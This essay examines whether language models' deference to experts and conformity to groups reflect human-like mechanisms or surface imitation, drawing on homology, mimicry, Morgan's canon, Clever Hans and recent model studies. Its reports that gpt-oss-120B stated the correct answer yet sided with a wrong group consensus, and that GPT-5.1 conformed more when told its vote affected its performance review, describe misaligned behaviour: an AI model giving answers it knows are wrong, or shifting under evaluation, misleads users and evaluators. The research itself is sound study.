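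A model's deference might count as homologous to human deference if descent through culture is allowed. Matthen defines a homology class as an original item together with things that evolved from it. Human deference could be the original item here, since people deferred to experts and wrote about it, and developers trained models on that writing. If people had habitually ignored experts, models would probably ignore them too. People also learn some of their deference from one another, so a model's deference might be seen as a new branch of an existing cultural tradition.

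If a language model reproduced a peculiar human habit that served no purpose, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, so the habit would seem to meet Remane's criterion of special quality for homology. But it would show only that the model learned from people, which nobody disputes, and not that the two share a mechanism. In animals, a distinctive shared detail is evidence of common ancestry, which is in turn evidence of a common mechanism. Copying doesn't support that second inference. A teacher who finds the same odd spelling mistake in two essays learns that one student copied from the other, but not whether the copier understood the essay.

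Copying a behaviour doesn't copy the mechanism that produces it. When a young blue tit learns to open milk bottles by watching another bird, it has already inherited the same kind of beak, eyes and brain. The two birds share a mechanism more because they are biologically related than because one copied the other. A language model isn't biologically related to the people whose words it learns from, so it has to develop its own way of producing the behaviour. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, argue that the identity of a cognitive trait depends on brain structures together with an organism's continuing interaction with its environment. By that standard, a network trained on text is a very poor candidate for homology with us.

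Deep homology may be a better comparison. Human writing gives a model ready-made distinctions, such as those between an expert and an amateur or a promise and a guess, and people use many of the same distinctions when they decide whom to believe. These could serve as common building blocks, as the gene Pax6 does in the eyes of mice and flies. But the two kinds of eye form images in quite different ways, so common building blocks would make a shared mechanism more likely without establishing one.

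### The case for mimicry

A written sentence usually records what someone said or did and leaves out most of the process behind it. In this respect, learning from text resembles mimicry. Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes, which keeps some predators away. The sound evolved because of this effect, and predators can't reliably tell from it whether the snake is venomous.

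Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, describe the general structure of mimicry. A mimic has an observable feature that resembles a feature of another creature, which biologists call the model. In that creature, the feature normally indicates a hidden trait. A receiver responds to the resemblance because of that connection, and this response explains why the mimic has the feature. For example, monarch butterflies' wing pattern indicates that they are toxic, and viceroys resemble them because predators avoid the pattern. A viceroy might also be toxic to some predators, but its wings are not good evidence of this, since mimicry already explains them.

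Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that pretraining rewards a network entirely for matching human text, so different text would have led to different output even in an otherwise identical world. Their argument is about consciousness, but it also applies to mechanisms. GPT-4o mini's deference to Andrew Ng, for example, may reflect how people write about famous experts, whether or not those experts are reliable. A person's agreement with an expert is some evidence that the person has made a judgement about the expert, but training on text in which people agree with experts could explain the model's agreement without any such judgement.

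The comparison has limits. A rattling sound protects a gopher snake, and chatbot users want fluent text, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from a model that insulted its users when someone mentioned Andrew Ng. The receiver's response therefore explains the model's fluency better than it explains its deference to authority, which may be a by-product. Schwitzgebel and Pober also acknowledge that post-training can reward a model for correct answers and successful action. If training rewarded a model for trusting reliable sources and penalised it for trusting unreliable ones, resemblance would no longer be the only reason for its deference.

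Mimicry also doesn't imply that the hidden trait is absent. Schwitzgebel and Pober imagine a butterfly whose easiest way of producing the monarch's colours is to make a toxic chemical. A mimic under enough pressure may have to acquire the trait itself, because a crude imitation eventually fails. Pretraining applies similar pressure. A network that predicted agreement after every mention of a credential would do badly when a character in a novel sees through a quack or a patient asks for a second opinion. Predicting those passages well takes some sensitivity to competence, motive and relevance. This is the best reason to think that copying human text could lead to something like the human process. But it doesn't show how close any particular model has come to that process, and a large collection of narrow rules might also predict most of the passages.

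### Origin and process

Arguments about models often conflate how a trait arose with how it works now. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues against humanlike mechanisms in models partly on the grounds that a child learning a language faces a different learning problem from a network in training. This is good evidence that the two acquire language differently, but weaker evidence about how each processes a given sentence afterwards.

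*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) separates how a model solves problems from how it acquired the ability to solve them. It tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on analogy problems and left open whether the model solved them by humanlike means. But it stated with certainty that GPT-3 had not acquired the ability as people do. It described the model's skill as "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" because the skill came from predicting text that people had written. That origin is only weak evidence about how the model solves the problems.

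The table gives an example of each combination of origin and process. "Like the human one" refers to a coarse level of description, such as recognising a shape and then choosing its name.

| Origin | Process like the human one | Process unlike the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from people | Alex, a grey parrot, said "four corner paper" when he saw square pieces of paper | A toy says "hello" when a child switches it on |
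| Arose without copying people | Cuttlefish appear to remember what they ate, where and when | Bats recognise other bats by the sound of their calls, where people rely on faces |

Alex is the important case for language models. He learned his words from people, and grey parrots often repeat human speech without applying it to anything. But Schwitzgebel and Pober count his remarks about paper as true signals, because he made them in response to the shape in front of him. The toy's "hello" also comes from people, but it depends only on the switch, not on anything about the listener.

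Real models can give humanlike answers while being organised in an unfamiliar way, which *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls "alienness". In one of its examples, models can give plausible answers to personality questionnaires even though their traits correlate much more strongly than people's do. We can infer only a little about how conscientious a person is from how outgoing they are, but we may be able to infer much more about a model. This suggests that something other than a human personality is generating the answers.

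The authority effect belongs, at least in large part, in the top row of the table, because models learned about experts from human writing, but its column is still undecided. Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that, once mimicry can explain a behaviour, anyone who infers the hidden trait must either find direct evidence of it or show that the behaviour requires it. For persuasion, direct evidence would have to come from inside the model. To show that the behaviour requires a humanlike process, an experimenter would need situations where a simple link between credentials and agreement gives the wrong prediction, such as when an eminent cardiologist speaks on a subject outside cardiology.

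## Should the simpler explanation be preferred?

A model that complies more readily with Andrew Ng than with Jim Smith might be weighing how far to trust each man, or following a learned link between expertise and agreement. Psychologists have long faced similar choices about animals, and many follow Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, nobody should credit behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. The canon seems to favour the learned link, but philosophers dispute whether it is sound, and it is unclear which explanation of a model's behaviour counts as lower.

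### What Morgan meant

Morgan's contemporaries often saw reasoning in clever animal behaviour. If a dog learned to open a latched gate with its nose, they might suppose it understood how the latch worked. Fitzpatrick explains in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan thought the dog might have learned by trial and error, coming to associate a movement with getting what it wanted. Morgan called this kind of learning intelligence and ranked it below reason.

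In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan used "higher" and "lower" to describe an order of evolution. He held that higher processes evolved out of lower ones, so an animal might be able to learn from experience but not yet to reason. Researchers therefore needed good grounds for assuming that an animal had the higher process. In the second edition, in 1903, he added that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation if there is already "independent evidence" that the animal has the higher process.

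Morgan did not intend the canon as advice to prefer simple explanations, though later writers often treated it that way. He accepted that reason was often the simpler explanation of an animal's behaviour, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, a sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of river erosion.

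Morgan also thought that people know only their own minds directly and have to interpret all others by comparison. To show the danger of this, he imagined an intelligent chronometer, a precise clock driven by a spring, that studies other timepieces. If it could see only their dials, it would probably assume that they all had springs. If it could open a kitchen clock, it would find familiar cogs but also unfamiliar weights and a pendulum, and it would be wise to give no opinion on the kitchen clock's psychology. Morgan recommended the same restraint about insects, whose nervous systems are so different from ours. He was not persuaded by the argument that insects must think as we do because they live in the same world, since living in that world had not given them bodies like ours. A language model has even less in common with us physically than an insect does.

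Morgan described three ways to estimate an animal's mind. A dog might have the same lower faculties as a person but lack the highest, or have every human faculty in a weaker form, or have some faculties that are stronger than ours and others that are weaker or missing. He considered the third the most probable and the hardest to work with. In the case of persuasion, this third possibility would allow a model to know far more about experts' reputations than any person does, yet have nothing like a wish to please them.

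### Is the canon a good rule?

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's reasoning to two assumptions, though their main aim is not to defend the canon. One is that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one. The other is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Suppose a dog can learn to open a gate by trial and error alone. A dog that could reason could also learn by trial and error, so opening gates would not explain why reasoning evolved.

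The assumption about advantage roughly carries over to language models, because training tends to strengthen a more elaborate process only if it improves the model's predictions or increases its reward. The other assumption is less secure, because a network can keep a sophisticated process after losing the cruder one that came before it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It memorised answers, then developed a general method, and later lost the memorised answers.

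The psychologist Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, defends the canon as a counterweight to people's habit of automatically explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions. Such explanations help people predict one another but may not reveal what is going on inside. For example, a driver who moves off at a green light may be reasoning that the cross traffic has stopped, following a learned routine, or avoiding honking from the cars behind. Karin-D'Arcy would accept the most general mechanism that reasonably explains the behaviour until further tests rule it out.

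She also rejects the inference that an animal must share a mental process with people because it behaves as they do. She reads the canon as permitting researchers to generalise across situations within a species, but not across species within a situation. It isn't obvious what should count as a species among language models. The auditing experiment found that several current models give more weight to critics with no stake in the outcome. That might be independent evidence that those models are sensitive to a source's motives, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4o mini, which is much older.

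Fitzpatrick thinks that comparative psychologists should give up the canon. In its most common version, researchers should adopt the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Fitzpatrick objects that if the data fit two explanations equally well, they give no reason to believe either, and a researcher can wait for more data. In a weaker version, researchers need only withhold belief in the more sophisticated explanation until they have ruled out the less sophisticated ones. He finds this one-sided, because researchers can also be too quick to accept a less sophisticated explanation. Many twentieth-century psychologists assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Karl von Frisch worked for decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing, and throughout he could have settled for the explanation that bees follow the scent of returning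 foragers.

Fitzpatrick's replacement, which he calls evidentialism, is to endorse an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether these are higher or lower. He quotes Sober's remark that the only "prophylactic" we need is "empiricism". The rule for updating odds shows what this means for persuasion:

$$\frac{P(S\mid D)}{P(I\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid S)}{P(D\mid I)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(I)}$$

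If an authority effect is 90% likely under both a shared mechanism and surface imitation, observing it does not change the odds between them. If another result is 80% likely under a shared mechanism and 20% likely under imitation, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of a shared mechanism by four.

In these terms, the canon can affect only the starting odds, $P(S)/P(I)$. Some of its defenders argue that lower processes are more common in nature and so more probable to begin with. Fitzpatrick accepts this in particular cases, such as the fruit fly, whose brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts. But he sees no reason to penalise every higher explanation in every species.

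Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, argues that Morgan's canon is a poor remedy even for anthropomorphism, the bias it is supposed to correct. In a 1961 photograph, a chimpanzee named Ham seems to be grinning with pride on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space, but chimpanzees make this face when they are afraid. Fear takes no less intelligence than happiness, so a rule against overestimating intelligence would not stop people from mistaking one for the other.

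Dacey also doubts that an instruction to be careful does much good. In experiments he cites, people had to say quickly whether a picture showed a tool or a weapon, just after glimpsing a black or a white face. Telling them to avoid using race increased their racial bias. Planning to think the word "accurate" whenever they saw a black face did not reduce the bias, but planning to think "safe" did. He infers that people correct a bias better when they think of a specific counterexample than when they try to be accurate in general. The experiments were about race, so they bear only indirectly on the study of animals or models. But the advice is easy to follow. A researcher who reads a deferential reply from a model could recall that nonsense text also changes models' choices, and that a hint of promotion made some models yield less.

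Dacey makes a similar complaint about evidentialism. Waiting for enough evidence is good advice, but the same bias can affect a researcher's judgement of how much is enough.

### Which account of a model is simpler?

Even someone who accepts the canon has to decide which explanation of a model's deference is the lower one. Three forms of surface imitation could explain it, and they belong at different points on Morgan's scale. A learned link between credentials and agreement is an obvious candidate for the lower explanation because it closely resembles the associations that Morgan ranked below reason. Recalling a published experiment also seems fairly low. Playing a character is harder to place, because a model that works out how an assistant with certain beliefs would respond to an expert is doing something at least as sophisticated as weighing the expert's word for itself.

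The human process might also be simpler than it seems. Karin-D'Arcy discusses an experiment in which people and two rhesus monkeys judged whether a display was dense or sparse and could decline to answer. Their choices followed the same pattern. The people said afterwards that they had declined when they felt uncertain, which might suggest that the monkeys felt uncertain too. Karin-D'Arcy points out that both species might instead have used a simple association, and that the people might have come up with their explanation afterwards. People who comply with an expert could also be acting on a simple association and explaining it later. If an expert's title triggers a habit of agreement in people, a model's learned link between titles and agreement might be the same mechanism at that level of description.

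We could judge simplicity by compactness instead of Morgan's scale. Suppose a model has to deal with 1,000 credentials and 1,000 subjects. Storing a separate link for every pair would take a million entries. Storing the field of each credential and subject would take only 2,000 entries and a way of comparing fields, and it would also let the model handle a credential and a subject it has never encountered together.

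In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to show that compactness matters. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes, whereas its training text takes up at least 4,000 and perhaps 15,000. The model is far too small to contain everything it learned from, so it cannot be a table of memorised text. Gilestro acknowledges that this argument has limits, since models do memorise particular passages, and ordinary file-compression programs also shrink text without understanding it.

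Compactness supports the shared-mechanism account less than it first appears to. The crudest rule, agreeing more whenever any credential appears, is more compact than either system in the example. It makes more mistakes, so whether training favours it depends on how often the training text contains cases it gets wrong and how much those errors add to the training loss. A compact rule may also depend on a lot of other processing. Karin-D'Arcy gives the example of predicting that a woman will take another bite because she is eating. This sounds simpler than calculating the probability from her rate of biting and the food left on her plate, but an observer has to process much the same details to recognise that she is eating. Likewise, a model can't compare an expert's field with the subject until it has identified both.

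A compact process need not be a human one. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method that is far more compact than a list of memorised sums, but that people do not use. A model might also handle advice by an equally general method that no person follows.

Whether it is simpler to give one explanation for the same behaviour in people and models than to give two depends on what we choose to count. Fitzpatrick reports an argument about chimpanzees based on the number of evolutionary changes. If chimpanzees and people behave alike, supposing that a common ancestor had the relevant process can require fewer changes than supposing that each species evolved its own. Models share no ancestor with us, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Simplicity therefore gives no clear answer about persuasion, and neither does the canon.

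### The risk of underrating models

Researchers who try hard to avoid anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities where there are none) can make the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, by judging other minds by human standards without good reason. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner describes a form of this bias that he calls anthropofabulation, which is setting the standard for a mental ability by an exaggerated idea of how well people usually perform.

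Buckner's main example is the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see or want. Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, requires evidence that they can reason about mental states abstractly and across very different situations, but he accepts that people rarely do this in everyday life. Buckner adds that an unreliable judgement can still be sensible. A low-ranking animal that runs from every faint sign of anger will often run unnecessarily, but missing real anger could get it killed.

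This bias could enter research on persuasion through a test of whether a model defers to an eminent cardiologist who gives advice outside cardiology. People may defer too, either from habit or because checking an expert's field isn't worth the trouble. Researchers who assume that people wouldn't defer could easily take a model's deference as evidence that it lacks the human process. The experiment can provide evidence about a shared mechanism only if people respond to the same prompts.

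Millière and Rathkopf warn against "auxiliary oversight", assuming that a model lacks an ability because it fails a test of it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Safety training could hide deference in a similar way. A model that always refuses a dangerous request might still give an expert's word extra weight, but not enough to change its answer. This is one reason to be cautious about the pilot with GPT-4o, in which many comparisons could not have shown an effect.

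They also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem by a different method from ours. A calculator's method differs from a schoolchild's, but that does not make it less reliable. The criticism is fair as a point about competence, but it does not support the claim that models and humans share a mechanism.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise claims that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine. Their reply to the first is that evolution selects organisms for leaving descendants, yet nobody concludes that people are just "next-child producers". A simple training objective can likewise produce a complicated system. The strongest form of the second claim defines cognition as human, which leaves nothing to investigate. They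 say they are defending the possibility of cognition in general, not of humanlike cognition. Their argument rebuts a bad reason for believing in surface imitation but gives little reason to believe in a shared mechanism.

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks that many sceptics about AI fall into what he calls the mimicry trap. They start out convinced that a machine cannot have some ability, and when it behaves as if it does, they reclassify the behaviour as imitation in a way that no evidence could overturn. He sees the same pattern in how people responded to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Eighteen prominent men examined her and confirmed in writing that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without naming any flaw that better poems could have corrected. Gilestro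 stresses that he is comparing only the arguments, not the wrongs done to Wheatley with the treatment of AI.

Gilestro suggests that a sceptic should say in advance what measurable result would change their mind, and should be willing to apply the same standard to a person or an animal. The claim that a model lacks "real" understanding can't be tested if the lack would make no observable difference. Gilestro argues that such a claim also violates parsimony, because it adds an undetectable property just to preserve a conclusion.

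Surface imitation can be a testable claim. Someone who thinks GPT-4o mini only associates credentials with agreement can predict that it will mishandle an unfamiliar title, and can drop the idea if it doesn't. People who believe in a shared mechanism should make a similar prediction. Gilestro is arguing that models are intelligent, so much of his evidence, such as their success on hard mathematical problems, would fit equally well with an intelligent process that is nothing like a human one.

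### The difference that training makes

Sceptics can reply that these lessons from animal research do not carry over to language models, because developers trained the models on examples of the behaviour in question. New Caledonian crows, by contrast, bend wire into hooks without any training on descriptions of people doing it.

Gilestro agrees that it is routine good practice to check whether a test or its answers appeared in a model's training text. He objects only to sceptics who dismiss every result on these grounds without checking. He points out that human mathematicians also learn from other people's solutions, and nobody faults them for it. He cites a mathematical agent built on Google's Gemini that produced apparently new solutions to five of Paul Erdős's open conjectures. Human mathematicians confirmed that the solutions were correct.

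The comparison with mathematics works less well for persuasion. A correct solution to an open problem is hard to produce by copying, because there is no existing solution to copy, and a mathematician can check it. But a model can easily copy the way people agree with experts, and there is no correct amount of agreement to judge its answer by.

The training history is therefore evidence for imitation, and better evidence than the canon could supply. Fitzpatrick's evidentialism can accommodate it because he counts any relevant information as evidence, not only behaviour. In the formula above, it lowers the starting odds of a shared mechanism. But it can't settle every result. It easily explains a simple authority effect, but would do much less to explain a detailed pattern of human responses that hardly anyone had written down.

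### Five tests

Since neither the canon nor the training history decides between the accounts, researchers need experiments in which the accounts predict different results. Five kinds would help:

- **Remove the cue.** The experimenter takes away the reason to comply but leaves its wording in place, for instance by mentioning Andrew Ng without saying that he endorsed the request. This guards against success through an unintended cue, as in the case of Clever Hans.
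- **Change the surface.** The experimenter expresses the same reason in unfamiliar terms. Voudouris and colleagues give a warning from computer vision, where networks that recognise objects as well as people do can fail after changes to an image that no person would notice.
- **Compare behavioural signatures.** People and models respond to the same prompts while the experimenter varies conditions such as the expert's field and motives.
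- **Intervene inside.** The experimenter changes a model's internal activity and observes whether its compliance changes.
- **Vary the training.** Researchers compare models that learned from different text or received different post-training.

A model could handle advice in a general but nonhuman way and still give the same results as a shared mechanism would when the experimenter removes the cue or changes the surface. Comparing signatures is more likely to reveal the difference, particularly where people make characteristic mistakes. A model may also combine processes, as in the trained networks Millière and Rathkopf describe, which use several methods for the same task at once. Its results could then fall between two of the predictions below. The table uses authority as the example, and "lift" means the extra compliance that an expert's endorsement produces.

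| Test | Shared mechanism | Recalled experiments | Learned cue-response links | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue: name the expert but no endorsement | The lift disappears | The lift may remain if the prompt still resembles a known study | Much of the lift remains, because the name is still there | The lift disappears, because the character has no advice to follow |
| Change the surface: invent a title and explain it | The lift remains | The lift disappears | The lift shrinks or disappears | The lift remains if the character would understand the explanation |
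| Compare signatures: vary the expert's field and motives | Compliance rises and falls as it does in people, including their mistakes | The match with people holds only for published conditions | Compliance depends on familiar wording and ignores a mismatch of fields | Compliance matches what people expect of such a character, even where real people behave differently |
| Intervene inside: weaken activity that tracks a source's reliability | The lift shrinks for many kinds of expert | Little changes, but weakening the memory of the study removes the lift | Little changes, but weakening the response to credential words removes the lift | The lift shrinks if this activity represents the character's own trust in the source |
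| Vary the training | The lift can develop when training rewards the use of reliable sources, even with few written examples of deference | The lift disappears if the training text omits the studies | The lift grows with the number of passages in which agreement follows a credential | The lift changes when post-training gives the Assistant a different character |

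## Could models be answering to a hidden cue, as Clever Hans did?

In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by responding to small movements that his questioners did not know they were making. He tapped out the answers with a forefoot, and also appeared to read, spell and name musical notes. He answered several people besides his owner, a Mr von Osten, which made a deliberate trick by the owner less likely. Psychologists call it a Clever Hans effect when a subject who lacks the ability being tested succeeds through a cue the experimenter did not intend.

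### How Pfungst tested the horse

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues asked the horse the same kinds of question, sometimes when the questioner knew the answer and sometimes when nobody present did. When they showed Hans cards with numerals, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests if the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

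Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear questions people spoke only inwardly, and he had experiments to support this. Hans answered wrongly in 19 of 20 tests when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and correctly in all 28 when he let it through. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers without asking Hans the question, even silently. He concluded that von Osten's own expectations had produced the earlier results.

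Pfungst then tried blinkers. With large ones, Hans answered correctly in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinkers in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Earlier tests with smaller blinkers had been misleading, because in about a third of them nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. He was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse appeared to be able to answer without seeing him.

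Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans started tapping.

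Hans failed when Pfungst removed the cue but kept the task the same, and he tapped when Pfungst gave the cue without the right task. Hans was skilled at noticing movements that people standing nearby had missed.

### Contamination and Asch's experiment

A chat model in a text experiment has no questioner to watch, but it might recognise a famous experiment and repeat the published result. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a test or its results appear in a model's training text.

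In the 1950s, Solomon Asch ran one of the most famous of these experiments, a study of conformity. He sat a volunteer in a room with six to eight other people and asked each person which of three lines was the same length as another line. The others were working for him, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. *The power of social influence* reports that his 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials, and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. Other accounts put Asch's own figure at about 32%.

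The lines were easy to judge. According to All About Psychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd Even If You Knew They Were Wrong?*, 35 of 37 people who judged them alone made no mistakes, so the people who went along with the group could almost certainly have answered correctly by themselves. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes that the odd situation may have made some of them doubt their own judgement, so fear of disapproval need not be the whole explanation. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* argues that the conformity is less impressive than the fact that people contradicted a unanimous group two-thirds of the time.

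### PsyAgentBench

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) introduced PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments adapted to separate a model's response to a task from its response to the task's fame. In the named condition, the prompt named the experiment the model was in, for example a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the blind condition, the same task appeared as routine work, with no psychological vocabulary.

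Bose also gave the model either the textbook version of a task or a version with the same structure but invented content. For Asch's experiment, the invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols. Some prompts added a sentence describing the model either as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, or as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Bose released 41,904 trials in total.

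In the Asch task, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer before the model's turn. Bose ran it on two Llama models from Meta and on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often each model followed the group. Each figure is based on 120 trials.

| Model | Material | Blind | Named | Named, with the agreeable personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
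| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

Removing the experiment's name took away the cue that gpt-oss-120B was responding to, as the blinkers did with Hans. A researcher who tested the model only with the name included would have concluded that it was more than twice as conformist as people. The model had not misjudged the lines. In its explanations, it gave the right answer and then wrote that it was following the group's consensus anyway.

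The blind results also count against the simplest recall account, in which gpt-oss-120B recognises the study and automatically repeats its outcome. The blind prompt for the textbook version still contained Asch's lines and a unanimous group, so on this account the model should have followed the group there too. Either it did not recognise the study without the name, or recognising it was not enough to make it follow the group.

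Recall better explains Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour when the prompt combined the name with the agreeable personality. Its conformity fell from 46.2% with lines to 3.8% with symbols, as we would expect if it was recalling that experiment. The symbols were harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of them wrong when answering alone, but a harder task would normally increase conformity. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B kept most of its conformity when symbols replaced lines, so its behaviour depended less on the details of the textbook experiment.

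Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. One tested anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to an arbitrary number they have just seen. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means that estimates simply follow the number, people score about 0.49. The model's median score was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Naming the experiment made almost no difference. The high scores may not reflect a bias, because the arbitrary number was the only clue to an invented quantity. People also anchor when they know something about the answer but not enough to be sure, and Bose did not test the model on such questions.

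In framing experiments, people usually prefer a sure outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, but prefer a gamble when the same options are described in terms of lives lost. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such difference. In the named condition, the difference was 62 percentage points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one, compared with about 50 in people. If the model were repeating a remembered result, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem, so it may instead have learned in general terms how framing experiments turn out.

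Naming the experiment did not always produce the human result. People tend to persist with a failing project if they have already spent money on it, an effect of about 35 points. The model showed almost no sunk cost effect under any condition, though the prompts stated that abandoning the project would save money.

In another experiment, the model had to divide points between its own group and another. People tend to favour their own group in this task even when the groups are arbitrary. When the prompt included no personality, the model refused the task in 10% to 24% of trials. Bose at first missed these refusals because the software searched for straight apostrophes and the model's output contained curly ones. The remaining answers showed modest favouritism when the prompt named the experiment, but they are hard to interpret because the refusal rate differed between conditions.

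A test of reciprocity, one of Cialdini's seven principles, failed. Another participant asked the model for something costly, sometimes after doing it a favour. With or without the favour, the model always complied when it had the agreeable personality and almost never did when it had the sceptical one. Without a personality, the favour raised compliance in one version of the task and lowered it in another.

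The main difficulty with PsyAgentBench is that naming an experiment in the prompt can also act as an instruction. A prompt that mentions a conformity experiment reveals which behaviour is being tested, and a model trained to be helpful might produce that behaviour without drawing on anything it learned about Asch. Bose acknowledges this and suggests mislabelling the tasks, for instance by calling the Asch task an anchoring study. This test would serve the same purpose as Pfungst's deliberate movements, but Bose has not yet run it.

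The study has other limits. It tested more than one model only on the Asch task, and none of the three models was a frontier model. For some effects, including framing, the textbook and invented versions each used a single scenario. A result of 0% in 120 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Conformity when nobody names the experiment

Models can follow a group without any mention of Asch. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) reports an experiment on six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times per sentence, to show which words it was already likely to produce. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never produced,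 some close in meaning to its most frequent word and some far from it.

Next, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the same sentences, first alone and then after seeing the answers of up to ten other participants. Those participants all chose the same word, one that the model had chosen less often when alone. With ten participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often on average if they already found it plausible, and 30 points more often if it was new but close in meaning. If it was far in meaning, there was no change. For plausible words, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33.

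None of these prompts named a psychology experiment, and the sentences had no well-known human result for a model to repeat, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The models never yielded on the words that were far in meaning, which are the closest match to Asch's experiment, where the group's answer was plainly wrong.

This does not necessarily mean that the models gave the group any less weight when its answer was far-fetched. Suppose the group multiplies the odds of choosing its answer by some fixed number $k$:

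$$\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} = k \times \frac{p_{\text{alone}}}{1-p_{\text{alone}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{alone}}$ is the probability that the model chooses the answer by itself, and $p_{\text{group}}$ is the probability after it has seen the group. If $k$ is 10, a word that the model would choose 40% of the time rises to 87%. A word that it would choose once in 10,000 times rises to about once in 1,000, an increase that would probably not show up in 100 trials. The same influence can therefore look large on an open question and go undetected on a clear one.

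Asch's subjects moved much further on a clear question. If people answering alone made mistakes on, say, 1% of trials, raising this to 37% would require a $k$ of almost 60. We can't calculate a comparable figure for the models on the words far in meaning, because the models chose those words too rarely in either condition.

Difficulty also mattered in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which tested 12 open models on nine tasks with seven scripted participants. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. The models switched to the group's wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that models found hardest.

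One task was a version of Asch's experiment with lines made of equals signs. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, followed the group on more than 32% of these trials. The smaller models often failed the line task even without a group, so the right answer was less clear to them than to Asch's subjects.

Some models also respond to whether the group will see how they voted. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following others to fit in from following them because they may be right. They asked models whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. They gave each model a private preference, told it that other people preferred the other fruit, and described its vote as either secret or visible to everyone.

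Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. The other people's opinions were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference. Making the vote public hardly affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any of these versions, though it followed a speaker more often when the prompt showed colleagues backing that speaker at earlier meetings.

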